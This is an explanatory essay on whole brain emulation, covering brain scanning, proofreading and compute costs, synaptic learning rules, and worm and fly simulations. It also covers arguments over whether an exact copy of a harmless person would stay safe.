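# Could a machine copy a human brain exactly, and would the copy be safe?

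## What would it mean to copy a brain exactly, and why might that make machines safer?

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technique for building a computer model of a particular brain, detailed enough that the model thinks and acts as the brain did, and for the same reasons. Science fiction usually calls it mind uploading. Nobody has done it for a human. *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, a May 2026 article from the Allen Institute, a neuroscience institute in Seattle, gives an estimate of probably a few decades. Some people who worry about artificial intelligence are interested in the technique because a machine copied from a person would presumably start out with that person's values.

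A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, cells that signal to one another with brief electrical pulses called spikes. A neuron sends its spikes down a thin fibre, which meets other neurons at junctions called synapses. A spike arriving at a synapse usually releases a chemical that makes the next neuron more likely or less likely to fire. Some synapses are stronger than others. Their strengths change with use, and neurons also grow new synapses and lose old ones. Neuroscientists call this capacity for change plasticity, and most think memory and learning depend on it. Neurons also signal more slowly through neuromodulation, in which chemicals such as dopamine alter how whole populations of neurons respond.

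A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses that join them. It shows their layout at one point in time, but it doesn't include the update rules, which are the biological rules by which neurons and synapses change with experience over seconds to years.

### From tissue to running model

The modern plan for copying a brain goes back to *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. It divides the work into scanning a brain, translating the scan into a software model, and running the model. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), the most thorough recent review, keeps roughly this order but gives much more weight to recording the brain while it is alive.

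Researchers first record activity in the living brain, because neurons in a dead brain do not fire. They insert electrodes, or make neurons glow when active and film them. They can also switch chosen neurons on or off to see how the rest respond. The recordings help to set values that the wiring alone does not determine, such as how readily a given neuron fires. Researchers later use recordings to test the model, since a good model should reproduce activity that was not used to build it.

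The scan itself, in the usual plan, destroys the brain. Technicians fix the tissue chemically, cut it into slices some tens of nanometres thick and photograph every slice. They mostly use electron microscopes, because nerve fibres and synapses are too small for traditional light microscopes to resolve, as Jain and Lichtman (2026) explain. Electron microscopy shows shapes well and chemistry badly. That is a real gap: Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations* makes the point that each neuron may behave in its own way because of its particular set of ion channels, the molecules that produce its electrical signals. (Other routes exist on paper. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, describes tiny devices that each learn to imitate one neuron and then take its place, until no biological neurons remain.)

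Translation turns the pictures into a model. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice, people correct its mistakes, and the team then works out where the synapses are, what type each cell is and what numbers to use in its equations. Sandberg and Bostrom's central hypothesis is that the team can do this without understanding how a brain produces thought, so long as it has a complete enough database of the parts and knows the local rules by which each part changes from moment to moment. They admit that some understanding is necessary, if only to know which data matter and whether the result works.

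This hypothesis explains much of the technique's appeal for safety, because a team could copy a person's kindness without having to find it in the tissue or define it. It also means the team could copy a cruel streak without noticing.

In the last stage, a computer runs the model, which needs something to perceive and something to move. That can be a robot or a simulated body in a simulated world. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that modeling the brain and some parts of the body will be enough. The body matters because the brain also responds to hormones and other chemical signals from it, and Zanichelli and colleagues include these among the inputs a model may have to receive.

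### Simulation and emulation

A model can behave like a brain without working like one. Zanichelli and colleagues use the word simulation for a model that matches a brain's outputs but may not reproduce the processes inside the brain that cause them. An emulation matches the outputs because it reproduces those processes, at a chosen level of detail.

Sandberg and Bostrom give the distinction a mathematical form. Let *x(t)* be the state of the brain at time *t*, and *I* its input. The brain moves to its next state by some rule *f*, and its behaviour *O* depends on its state by another rule *g*:

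*x(t+1) = f(I, x(t))*, *O(t) = g(x(t))*

A model has its own state *X* and its own rules *F* and *G*. It simulates the brain if, when it starts from a matching state and receives the same inputs, its behaviour stays within some tolerance of the brain's. It is an emulation if *F* is also the same rule as *f*, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states. An emulation therefore has to produce its behaviour by the same process as the brain, which a simulation need not do.

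Brains are probably chaotic, which means that tiny differences at the start grow until two runs no longer match, so no model could track a brain indefinitely. Sandberg and Bostrom propose a weaker standard, that the model's errors should be smaller than the brain's own random noise. A copy that meets this standard will do things the original might well have done, even if the original did something else. I think such a copy is as exact as anyone could reasonably ask, since a person's own brain would not repeat itself either.

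Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a diary. Suppose that engineers train a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, on one person's diary. The model learns the statistical patterns of the text and can produce new entries with the writer's style and opinions. If someone asks it about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make up something plausible. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory, or report that there was none. More training on the same diary would not remove this difference, because a diary holds far less information than it would take to specify the brain that wrote it.

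For safety, the important cases are like the childhood memory. A model trained on a gentle person's diary would write gently about the kinds of things that person wrote about. But the diary is poor evidence of how the model would act with unfamiliar powers, or under pressures the writer never faced.

### How much of a brain is enough?

Emulations vary in fidelity, meaning how closely they match the brain they came from. Zanichelli and colleagues rate models on two sets of scales. One covers what the model does: how complex its behaviour is, how much personality it has, whether it copes with unfamiliar situations, and whether it learns over seconds, days or years. The other covers what is inside the model, including the accuracy of its wiring and its treatment of neuromodulation.

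They also set a minimum standard, the "minimal brain emulation", and count any model below it as only a simulation. The web edition of their report, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, briefly summarizes the conditions. Schons, who led the project, sets a stricter standard, called "biologically faithful" emulation, in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*.

| Feature | Minimal brain emulation (summary) | Biologically faithful emulation |
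|---|---|---|
| Neurons | Nearly all | All, with a virtual body |
| Wiring | Accurate connectome, down to synapses | Verified wiring diagram of all neurons |
| Model of each neuron | At least a point neuron, which ignores the cell's branches | Several linked compartments per cell |
| Cell types | Diverse | Diverse, including cells other than neurons |
| Timing | Fast enough to capture spikes | Milliseconds |
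| Plasticity | Not named | Full growth and pruning of connections |
| Neuromodulation | Not named | Interacting systems with feedback |

The minimum standard is far below an exact copy of a person. In the original edition, a "whole" brain means at least 90 percent of the neurons (95 percent in the web edition), so a model of a human brain could lack more than eight billion neurons and still qualify. A model with no plasticity might have a person's old memories but never form a lasting new one. A model can also meet every condition and still be inaccurate, because Zanichelli and colleagues treat faithfulness to the biological original as a separate measurement.

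A brain emulation can be generic or modelled on a particular person, and Sandberg and Bostrom's list of success levels includes both. A "species generic" emulation shows the full range of human behaviour and learning but need not resemble anyone in particular. The next level up is an individual emulation, which is more similar to the original brain than to any other and has most of that person's memories and skills. It is still not exact, because some of those memories and skills are missing. From here on, "exact copy" means an emulation of one particular person that matches that person, at the moment of copying, in every respect that affects thought and behaviour.

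Current models of individual human brains can easily miss what is particular to the person. Medical researchers build "digital twins" of patients' brains, but according to an article carried by MedBound Times, most of these perform barely better than a model that uses a random stranger's wiring. Twins also serve a different purpose from exact copies. The University of Warwick's *How close are we to building a digital copy of the human brain?* describes a twin as a model that researchers keep updating to follow the living brain as it changes. An exact copy isn't updated this way. It has its own experiences from the start and learns from them, so it may end up quite unlike the person it came from.

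### Three things "perfect" could mean

People who argue about perfect copies often mean different things. One meaning is a copy with the same atoms in the same places. Sandberg and Bostrom remark that such a duplicate would meet all their criteria, except possibly personal identity, but it would be a second biological brain rather than a computer program.

An exact copy could also mean one with the same causal workings, which Chalmers calls a functional isomorph. Each neuron, and any other part of the brain that matters, has a computational counterpart that responds to every input just as the original would. The copy can be made of any material, but it is possible only if computers can reproduce what the parts do. Copying is also much easier if details below some level don't matter, just as a programmer can ignore the exact currents in a chip and think in ones and zeros. Sandberg and Bostrom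 call this scale separation, and they accept that whole brain emulation would be infeasible without it.

In the remaining sense, a copy is exact if it behaves as the person does, by whatever means. If a model behaved like a harmless person in every situation that could arise, the people around it would be safe, whatever went on inside it. But testers can compare the model with the person in only a limited number of cases, and the diary example shows how little those may reveal about the rest.

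The safety argument requires the copy to have the same causal workings as the original brain. The copy need not match the brain atom for atom, but matching its behaviour in tests would not be enough. The workings must include the way the brain learns from experience, because a copy that began with a person's values but learned differently could soon develop in ways the person never would have. The argument doesn't require settling whether the copy is conscious or is the same person as the original, because its effect on other people depends on what it does.

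### The argument for safety

The 2008 roadmap did not make this argument. Its introduction gives reasons from brain research, economics, philosophy and the hope of "digital immortality", and the workshop behind it deliberately left ethics aside. Bostrom discussed the strategic questions in *Superintelligence* (2014), and *Whole brain emulation*, a profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, adapts its points from that book. One is that an emulation could inherit human motives, whereas it is unclear what goals, if any, many other kinds of advanced AI would have. In 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues listed easier alignment (making a machine's behaviour fit human values) among the reasons people pursue the field.

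Even *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, allows that an emulation would "in a sense" be an aligned or mostly aligned artificial general intelligence, a machine with the broad abilities of a human mind. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* examines a more practical hope, that emulations could multiply trusted human thinking during a critical period. These hopes do not automatically extend to a partial emulation, which borrows some of the brain's parts or methods without copying a whole person. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a discussion guide to Bostrom's book, warns that an AI built on only a few insights from the brain might be very unlike a human.

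Set out in steps, the argument has three premises:

1. Engineers can make an exact copy of a person.
2. If that person is harmless, the copy is harmless when it starts.
3. The copy stays harmless afterwards.

If all three premises hold, engineers can make a machine with human abilities that is safe and stays safe. The second premise looks almost true by definition, but it depends on finding a harmless person to copy, and on that person not having been harmless mostly because they lacked the opportunity to do harm.

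The impossibility objection challenges the first premise. If it succeeds, people can build at most an approximate copy, and the argument as stated no longer applies. The argument's defenders would then have to show that an approximate copy is also safe.

The objection from changing ideas of harm is to the third premise, and it applies even if the copy is perfect. Someone's concept of harm, meaning what they count as harm, can change while they remain just as unwilling to hurt others. They may come to believe that a certain act does not hurt others, or that it spares them something worse, and then do with a clear conscience what they would once have refused to do. Making the copy more faithful would not prevent this. Engineers could perhaps prevent it by leaving out plasticity, but people learn, so a copy that could not learn would fail the first premise.

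## What would have to be measured and computed?

To copy one person's brain, engineers would have to map about 86 billion neurons and at least 100 trillion synapses, measure how strongly each synapse acts, and know the rules for how synapses change. They would also need a computer big enough to run the copy. The mapping and computing are hard mainly because of their scale. Synapse strengths are harder to measure because they depend on molecules that the usual microscopes don't show. The rules for how synapses change are the hardest part, because nobody has a practical way to observe those changes in detail.

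### Photographing the wiring

The thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres wide (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre), and the gap at a synapse is only 20 to 30 nanometres. An ordinary light microscope blurs together objects less than about 250 nanometres apart. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, researchers who map wiring usually ask for voxels (three-dimensional pixels) 10 to 20 nanometres on each side.

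Electron microscopes reach this resolution by using electrons in place of light. Technicians first soak the tissue in a heavy metal such as osmium, which sticks to cell membranes and makes them stand out. Some microscopes fire a beam through thin slices of the tissue and form an image from the electrons that pass through. Others scan the surface of a block, shave off a layer and scan the surface underneath. The fastest machines sweep 91 beams across the tissue at once.

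Software then has to follow each fibre through the stack of images, and even rare mistakes add up. If each image covers 20 nanometres of depth, a fibre one millimetre long passes through 50,000 images. If the software has a one in 10,000 chance of losing the fibre at each image, its chance of following the whole millimetre correctly is 0.9999 to the power of 50,000, which is less than 1 percent. Some human nerve fibres are much longer, running from the top of the brain to the lower spine.

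Even a perfect set of electron microscope images would leave out most of the brain's chemistry. The strength of a synapse depends on how much chemical signal the first neuron releases, and on the number and type of receptors that detect it on the second neuron. The images show how big a synapse is, which is a clue to its strength, but they don't identify the receptors. They give only limited evidence of whether the synapse excites or inhibits the next neuron. They also tend to miss gap junctions, tiny channels through which some neurons pass electrical signals directly.

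Expansion microscopy, which dates from 2015, lets light microscopes resolve finer detail by enlarging the tissue. Technicians form a gel throughout a slice of preserved brain and attach the proteins to it. They then loosen the tissue's structure with chemicals and add water. The gel swells, and the proteins move apart but keep their arrangement. Technicians can repeat the process with further gels. After a 16-fold expansion, a microscope that can separate points 320 nanometres apart can separate points that were originally 20 nanometres apart. LICONN, a 2025 version of the method, achieved roughly that resolution in the mouse brain, though only about 50 nanometres in depth.

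The main advantage of expansion is that technicians can also stain the tissue with antibodies, which carry dyes and stick to particular proteins. LICONN's stains mark both sides of a synapse, distinguish excitatory synapses from inhibitory ones and show gap junctions. Another team has made more than 20 proteins visible in one piece of mouse brain by staining it repeatedly.

Twenty molecular labels may not be enough. Schons warns in *Building Brains on a Computer*, a 2026 essay, that an accurate model of a neuron might need hundreds. Zanichelli and colleagues propose an experiment that would help settle this. Researchers would record from neurons in a living animal, map the receptors on the same neurons after its death, and work out the smallest set of molecules that predicts how the synapses behaved. Until someone does this, a team that scanned a human brain would be guessing which molecules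 to stain. Expansion may also not work on a whole human brain, since nobody has tried it on anything close to that size and gels can stretch unevenly.

Some signals don't follow the wiring. Neurons release neuropeptides, small protein-like molecules that can spread through the tissue and act on cells some distance away. Chemists have found 500 to 850 peptides in the mouse brain, about half of them classical neuropeptides. A wiring diagram doesn't show where neuropeptides go, and researchers have working sensors for only about 12 to 15 neuromodulators and neuropeptides.

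### Why the person has to die first

Both kinds of microscopy need preserved, sliced tissue, so both destroy the brain. X-rays can pass through thicker tissue, but a high dose damages it. An international project to X-ray a whole human brain aims for a resolution of 300 nanometres, which is too coarse to show synapses.

A copy would therefore have to come from a static picture of a dead brain. Neuroscientists disagree about whether such a picture holds enough information. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) reports a survey of 312 neuroscientists on how the brain stores long-term memories. About 70 percent agreed that it does so mainly in the pattern of connections and the strengths of synapses, but respondents reached no consensus on exactly which physical features matter. The median estimate was around 40 percent for the chance that someone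 could extract any long-term memories from a static snapshot of a brain's structure, and about the same for the chance that a preserved brain could, in theory, yield a successful emulation.

Those answers are far from dismissive, but they are opinions about something nobody has done in a human. Recovering some memories also requires much less than making an exact copy.

Recordings from the living brain could fill in some of what the dead tissue lacks, but only for a tiny fraction of the neurons. Brain tissue scatters light, so even the best microscopes can resolve individual neurons only to a depth of about 1.3 millimetres, and a human brain is about 93 millimetres tall. These optical methods also require inserting genes into the neurons to make them glow, which is not currently an option in people.

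Electrodes work at any depth but have to pass through the tissue, and each one picks up only the neurons around it. Schons puts the usual limit at about 1,000 neurons per implanted chip, so recording a whole human brain would take about 86 million chips, and inserting them would do enormous damage. In one study of people having brain surgery, a single probe recorded up to about 100 neurons at once, usually for 10 to 20 minutes. Brain scanners such as fMRI leave the tissue unharmed and cover the whole brain, but they measure changes in blood oxygen, and each cubic millimetre of the image combines the activity of tens of thousands of neurons.

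Sampling a human brain's 86 billion neurons 200 times a second would give about 17 trillion readings a second. The largest recordings that distinguish single neurons, made in mice, sample about a million neurons twice a second, which is over eight million times fewer readings. Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that a complete recording of a human brain, neuron by neuron, is permanently out of reach. The obstacles they describe are physical, and no known method comes close to overcoming them, though "permanently" is a strong word for any technical limit.

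Engineers would instead have to predict how each neuron behaves from its shape, connections and molecules. They could learn to do this in small animals, where they can measure both structure and activity, and then apply the results to people. Even in these animals, watching activity isn't enough, because models with very different settings can produce the same activity. Experiments that switch chosen neurons on or off give much better evidence.

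### From a mouse to a person

Nobody had mapped a whole mouse brain at the level of synapses when Zanichelli and colleagues published their review. The largest densely reconstructed piece was a cubic millimetre, about 0.2 percent of the brain, and people had checked only a small fraction of its neurons. The figures for a whole mouse brain are therefore projections, and the figures for a human brain are projected from those.

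The best-known estimate for a mouse brain comes from a 2023 report by the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity. As Schons summarizes it, 20 electron microscopes would have to run for about five years and would produce about 500 petabytes of images (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). The imaging would cost $200 million to $300 million. Paying people to correct the software's mistakes would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion, and the whole project could take up to 17 years.

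The imaging part of this is simple to check. A 91-beam microscope manages at most about 200 million voxels a second once stoppages are taken into account. For a mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres, with voxels 10 nanometres wide:

500 mm³ ÷ (10 nm)³ = 5 × 10¹⁷ voxels

5 × 10¹⁷ ÷ (2 × 10⁸ per second) = 2.5 × 10⁹ seconds, or about 80 years

Twenty machines could finish that work in four years, close to the Wellcome figure. A human brain has about 2,400 times the volume, so one machine would take about 190,000 years. Finishing in a decade would require 19,000 machines, or 38,000 at the slower rate of 100 million voxels a second. Zanichelli and colleagues cite a published estimate of about 30,000. At their price of $0.5 million to $10 million each, 30,000 machines would cost $15 billion to $300 billion, and maintenance would cost about as much again every three to five years.

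Expansion microscopy is slower at present. LICONN took 6.5 hours to image about a thousandth of a cubic millimetre, and at that rate one microscope would need roughly 890,000 years to image a human brain. But LICONN used a fairly cheap, standard microscope. A faster design, ExA-SPIM, captures voxels about 56 times as quickly and costs no more than $250,000, though its images are too coarse to trace every fibre. A system with ExA-SPIM's speed and LICONN's detail would need about 16,000 microscope-years, or 1,600 machines working for ten years, but nobody has built one. Every extra round of staining would also mean imaging the brain again.

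| Projection | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 70 million | 86 billion |
| Brain volume used in the estimate | 500 mm³ | 1.2 million mm³ |
| Electron microscope-years, at 200 million voxels a second | 80 | 190,000 |
| Expansion microscope-years, at LICONN's speed | 370 | 890,000 |
| Raw images, at 10 nm and 2 bytes a voxel | 1 exabyte | 2 to 2.8 zettabytes |
| Memory to run a simple model | 1 to 2 terabytes | 1 to 3 petabytes |
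| Chips to run a simple model | 20 | 20,000 |

A zettabyte is a thousand exabytes, or a trillion gigabytes. The range in the table covers brains from 1,000 to 1,400 cubic centimetres. Images of a real sample of human brain, about a cubic millimetre in volume, took up 1.4 petabytes, which scales up to a similar total of about 1.6 zettabytes for a whole brain.

By one estimate, the world's entire digital storage in 2025 was around 16 zettabytes, and the raw images of one human brain would take up a large share of it. One compression program shrinks electron microscope images up to 128-fold without making the neurons harder to trace, which would bring a human brain down to roughly 16 to 22 exabytes. If the scan took a year, the microscopes would produce about 600 terabits of uncompressed data a second. Google has demonstrated more than 20 times that rate inside a single data centre. Storage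 would be expensive, but that is not a reason to think the project couldn't be done.

Proofreading is a bigger problem. In the human sample, experts spent more than 3.5 hours on each neuron they corrected. At that rate, 86 billion neurons would take about 300 billion hours, or a year's full-time work for 150 million people. The total could be lower, because most human neurons are in the cerebellum and many of those are small. It could be higher, because the sample was a slab only 0.17 millimetres thick and left out the distant parts of its neurons.

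Better software has already greatly reduced this estimate. PATHFINDER, an AI system from Google Research, generates many possible ways to join fragments of neurons and rejects results that don't look like real neurons. In a paper that had not yet been peer reviewed, its developers report that it lets people proofread 84 times as much tissue in the same time, which would cut the 300 billion hours to under 4 billion. Schons gives the system's speed as 67,200 cubic microns an hour, or about 18 billion hours for a human brain. Either way, the task would occupy millions of people for a year, so a human map depends on software that needs almost no checking.

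E11 Bio, a non-profit research organisation, is trying to make the neurons easier to tell apart. It uses viruses to carry genes into the brain, where each neuron makes its own random combination of marker proteins. The combination works as a barcode, so software can recognise two pieces of the same neuron even when a damaged slice separates them. In mouse tissue this made automatic tracing about eight times as accurate. Neurons have to be alive to make the proteins, so a person whose brain was to be copied would need the gene treatment before death. One of the better viruses that doctors could inject into the blood reaches only 5 to 20 percent of brain cells.

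Assuming that software will soon do nearly all the proofreading, Schons estimates that a first mouse map will cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. He multiplies this by 1,000 to get about $100 billion for a first human map. A human brain has roughly 1,000 times as many neurons as a mouse brain, but imaging costs depend on volume, which is 2,400 times as large. His optimistic budget for the first complete human emulation is tens of billions of dollars, less than his estimate for the map, so he must be assuming that costs will fall further. He says this budget could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

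### Running the model

Once a model exists, the main requirement is memory. A computer has to store the state of every neuron and synapse where its processors can reach it quickly. The 1 to 3 petabytes in the table work out to 12 to 35 kilobytes per neuron, including its synapses. The chips that run large AI systems each hold from 80 gigabytes to, in a recent version, 288 gigabytes, so storing a human brain model would take about 3,500 to 37,500 of them. Schons's figure of 20,000 chips, which is for very simple model neurons, is near the middle of that range.

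Estimates of the computation needed vary more. Zanichelli and colleagues allow 300,000 to 4 million operations a second for each neuron. For 86 billion neurons, that is at most about a third of an exaflop, where an exaflop is a billion billion operations a second. Schons gives about 10 exaflops. The synapses probably account for most of the difference. The neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, has an estimated 164 trillion of them. If a program updates each one 10,000 times a second, with six operations per update, the total is about 10 exaflops.

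Most of those updates are unnecessary, because human neurons on average fire only a few times a second. Updating a synapse only when a spike reaches it greatly reduces the calculation but not the memory, since the computer still has to store the synapse between spikes.

The chips also have to exchange spikes, which slows the simulation. A team at Fudan University in China has run a model with 86 billion simple neurons on about 14,000 chips. One second of brain activity took between one and two minutes to compute, even though the model had only 48 trillion synapses. According to Schons, the chips spent much of their time waiting for data from each other. The team had estimated the wiring from brain scans far too coarse to show individual neurons, so the experiment tested the hardware and did not copy anyone's brain. It suggests that the computers needed for a copy are closer to being ready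 than the data.

### Finding the update rules

In Sandberg and Bostrom's equations, a single rule moves the brain from one state to the next. It is useful to split that rule in two. Let *s* be the fast electrical activity of the neurons, *w* the strengths of the synapses, *I* the input from outside and *c* the chemical conditions, such as the level of dopamine:

*s(t+1) = f₁(I, s(t), w(t))*

*w(t+1) = f₂(s(t), w(t), c(t))*

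Neuroscientists understand the first rule fairly well, and have had good equations for the spikes of a single neuron since the 1950s. The second rule covers learning, and most models of whole brains leave it out by freezing the synapses, which means replacing the second equation with *w(t+1) = w(t)*. A frozen model can still respond to input, and it can retain information for as long as the activity lasts.

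Scientists do have candidates for parts of *f₂*. The best known is spike-timing-dependent plasticity. If the first neuron fires shortly before the second, the synapse between them gets stronger, and if it fires shortly afterwards, the synapse gets weaker. The effect fades as the interval grows. With Δ*t* as the time from the first neuron's spike to the second's, a common form of the rule is:

Δ*w* = *A₊* e^(−Δ*t*/*τ₊*) when Δ*t* is positive

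Δ*w* = −*A₋* e^(Δ*t*/*τ₋*) when Δ*t* is negative

This rule has only four numbers to measure, but they differ between types of neuron and can change with the chemical conditions. The rule also covers only one kind of change. Some synapses strengthen or weaken for less than a second, while others change over minutes or hours, and neurons take days or weeks to grow new branches and lose old ones. Each of these timescales involves different molecules. A brain scan can't reveal the rules, because many different rules could have led to the same arrangement of synapses.

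The direct way to find the rules for how a synapse changes would be to measure one in detail, stimulate it in a known way under known chemical conditions, wait, and measure it again. But the detailed measurements, which use electron or expansion microscopy, destroy the tissue, so a team can't measure the same synapse before and after it changes.

Gentler methods allow repeated looks but show much less. A glass electrode sealed onto a neuron measures its currents very precisely, but usually for only minutes or hours before the cell deteriorates. Microscopes can return to the same neurons in a living mouse for weeks, but at best they show details of about 500 to 1,000 nanometres, and a synapse is only 200 to 800 nanometres wide. Researchers can sometimes see a connection appear or vanish, but they can't count its receptors. Zanichelli and colleagues say that researchers still largely can't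 follow such changes reliably.

Researchers could get around this by using many similar neurons instead of one. They would grow them in dishes, give them all the same stimulation, and preserve some after a minute, some after an hour and some after a day. Comparing the groups would show how a typical neuron of that type changes. The number of samples grows quickly, though. As an illustration, testing every combination of 100 cell types, 100 patterns of stimulation, 10 chemical conditions and 10 waiting times would take a million samples. At half an hour per sample, imaging them all would take one microscope 57 years, far less than scanning a whole brain. But if the rules also depended on which other cells were nearby, or on what the neuron had done the week before, the number of samples could easily be hundreds of times larger.

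Neurons in a dish also lack the sleep, hormones and normal activity of a living brain, so rules that fit them might fail in a person. Researchers could test the rules by comparing the brains of animals that had learned a task with those of animals that hadn't. But animals' wiring differs even without the learning, so researchers would need to map many brains to see what the learning had changed. Zanichelli and colleagues consider this too expensive at present, even for small pieces of mouse brain.

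Scientists may need to find most of the rules only once. If a rule depends mainly on the type of cell, it should work for everyone, and each new copy would need only a new scan. But people's genes differ, and so do some of the proteins that change their synapses. An exact copy would have to include those differences, because they could affect how the person learns.

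## What have the attempts on worms, flies and mammals shown?

Researchers have used the wiring maps of a worm and a fly to build computer simulations that reproduce a few simple behaviours. The best-tested fly simulation also predicts fairly well which neurons trigger certain movements in living flies. But nobody has shown that a simulation behaves like one particular animal, or that it remembers anything the animal learned. Work on mammals has covered only small pieces of brain, or whole brains with largely guessed wiring.

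### The worm

*Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long, has 302 neurons by the usual count. Scientists published a map of its wiring in 1986, after 15 years of work, much of it spent tracing fibres by hand. The map has about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 gap junctions, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. Its makers had to combine images of five animals, so it doesn't show the wiring of any single worm.

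OpenWorm, an open project that began in 2011, aims to simulate the whole worm, from the molecules in its neurons to the movements of its body. Its simulated worm can crawl, but it can't yet do everything else a real worm does, such as finding food by smell, seeking out a comfortable temperature and learning. In the published version, signals travel only from the neurons to the body, so the worm can't react to what happens when it moves.

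BAAIWorm, a 2024 model, adds feedback between the worm's body and its surroundings. The simulated worm senses a chemical, its neurons drive 96 muscles, its body moves through simulated fluid, and its new position changes what it senses next. It zigzags towards the chemical much as real worms do. Removing the synapses or the gap junctions made the worm move forward less well, so the behaviour depends on the network.

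The model covers only that behaviour and 136 neurons, though. Its builders checked five of the neurons against electrical recordings and set the values for the others by grouping neurons with similar functions. They had no measurements of synapse strength, so they used a program to adjust the strengths until the activity of pairs of simulated neurons rose and fell together about as much as it does in real worms. Other sets of strengths might have matched the recordings just as well.

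A complete wiring diagram of the worm wasn't enough, mainly because researchers had few of the other measurements they needed. They had electrical recordings for only a small number of the worm's ion channels, so OpenWorm's builders took many values from other species. Recording the neurons is also difficult because the worm bends and stretches as it moves. One of the larger sets of recordings covers about 150 neurons in the head, at fewer than two images a second.

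A map of the worm's wiring also leaves out some of the signals between neurons. In one experiment, researchers used light to activate neurons in the worm's head and measured how signals travelled between 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often took routes that the wiring didn't predict, because neurons also release chemicals outside their synapses. The worm's genes encode more than 300 neuropeptides, and Zanichelli and colleagues found no simulation that includes them. Worms of the same age and sex can also differ in 40 to 50 percent of their synaptic connections.

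Nobody has yet had the full data on a worm and failed to make a working model from it. The worm is therefore weaker evidence against emulation than people sometimes claim when they point out that scientists have had the map for 40 years. In 2023 a group of neuroscientists proposed to collect much of the missing data by stimulating every neuron and recording how the others respond, which they expect to take thousands of hours of experiments. If a model built from that data also failed, the evidence against emulation would be much stronger.

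### How a fly's wiring became a running model

The fruit fly *Drosophila* has a far larger brain, and its model has passed harder tests. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) used a map of an adult female's brain to model 127,400 neurons joined by about 50 million synapses.

The map gave the team the number of synapses from each neuron to every other. A machine-learning program had already predicted, from the microscope images, which chemical each neuron releases, and the team used this to decide whether a neuron excites or inhibits its neighbours. They then calculated the strength of each connection, *w*, by multiplying its synapse count by 0.275 millivolts, with a plus sign for excitation and a minus sign for inhibition.

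Every neuron in the model follows the same equations. Let *v* be its voltage and *g* the input it is currently receiving:

*dv/dt = (g − (v − V_rest)) / T*

*dg/dt = −g / τ*

When an upstream neuron fires, *g* increases by *w* after a delay of 1.8 milliseconds. This input pushes the voltage up or down, then fades, and the voltage drifts back to its resting value of −52 millivolts. If the voltage reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires, resets and can't fire again for 2.2 milliseconds. The time constants *T* and *τ* are 20 and 5 milliseconds.

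According to the equations, a single spike that arrives through *n* synapses raises a neuron's voltage by at most about 0.043*n* millivolts. The voltage has to rise by 7 millivolts for the neuron to fire, so one spike would need to arrive through about 160 synapses. Most connections have far fewer, so neurons usually fire only when several inputs arrive close together.

The 0.275 millivolts is the model's only free parameter, meaning the only number the team chose to make the model work. The other values came from earlier experiments and models.

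No neuron in the model fires by itself, so the team makes some sensory neurons fire and watches where the activity goes. When they made sugar-tasting neurons fire 200 times a second, 455 neurons responded. One was MN9, a motor neuron that helps extend the proboscis, the fly's tube-like mouth. A hungry fly also extends its proboscis when it tastes sugar. The team then shuffled the connection strengths and tried again, with the sugar neurons firing 100 times a second. MN9 fired in every run with the real strengths but in only one of 100 runs with shuffled ones, so the result depends on how the fly's brain is wired.

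### What the accuracy figure measures

Shiu and colleagues' largest test used 106 neuron types from the brain's feeding region. For each type, the model predicted whether activating it would make MN9 fire. The team then activated the same type in living flies, using genes that make neurons respond to light, and watched the proboscis.

| | Flies extended the proboscis | Flies did not |
|---|---|---|
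| Model predicted extension | 10 types | 1 type |
| Model predicted no extension | 4 types | 91 types |

The model was right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95 percent. But most types do nothing to the proboscis, so someone who predicted "no extension" every time would have been right 87 percent of the time. It is more impressive that 10 of the model's 11 positive predictions were correct, since only 14 of the 106 types had any effect.

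The model was right on 91 percent of the 164 predictions that the team could test, and on 84 percent if the 106 types in the table are excluded. Some of the correct predictions were discoveries. For example, earlier work had suggested that the poorly understood Ir94e taste neurons attract flies to food. In the model, these neurons suppressed feeding, and experiments on living flies confirmed that they do.

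The model was right on 91 percent of specific questions about feeding and grooming, such as whether a neuron responds to sugar or whether the fly needs that neuron to eat. Shiu and colleagues chose these behaviours partly because scientists already knew a lot about the neurons involved. The 91 percent doesn't measure how much of a fly's behaviour the model captures, or how accurately it predicts the timing or amount of neural activity. The team doesn't expect the model's firing rates to be accurate.

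Some of the model's mistakes come from what it leaves out. Its neurons are silent at rest, so inhibiting them has no effect, and the model fails where a real brain works by switching off neurons that are normally active. It also failed to show that a cell type called Usnea matters. When the team disabled a gene that neurons need to make neuropeptides in only those cells, the flies behaved as if the cells had been silent. The model has no neuropeptides, so it couldn't have got this right. It also has no internal states such as hunger.

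Still, a model with one adjustable number did surprisingly well without most of the detailed measurements a copy is supposed to need. Some circuits may be much easier to emulate than the list of missing data suggests. It would be risky to assume the same of people. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026), the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault points out that fly brains are very similar from one fly to the next, and that their wiring largely determines what they do. In the mammalian cortex, learning plays a much bigger part.

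### Has anyone uploaded a fly?

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly. Its video shows a virtual fly walking, cleaning its head, turning towards a smell and eating. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, Eon based the brain on Shiu and colleagues' model. The new part was the connection to a simulated body, and Eon had not released the code for it.

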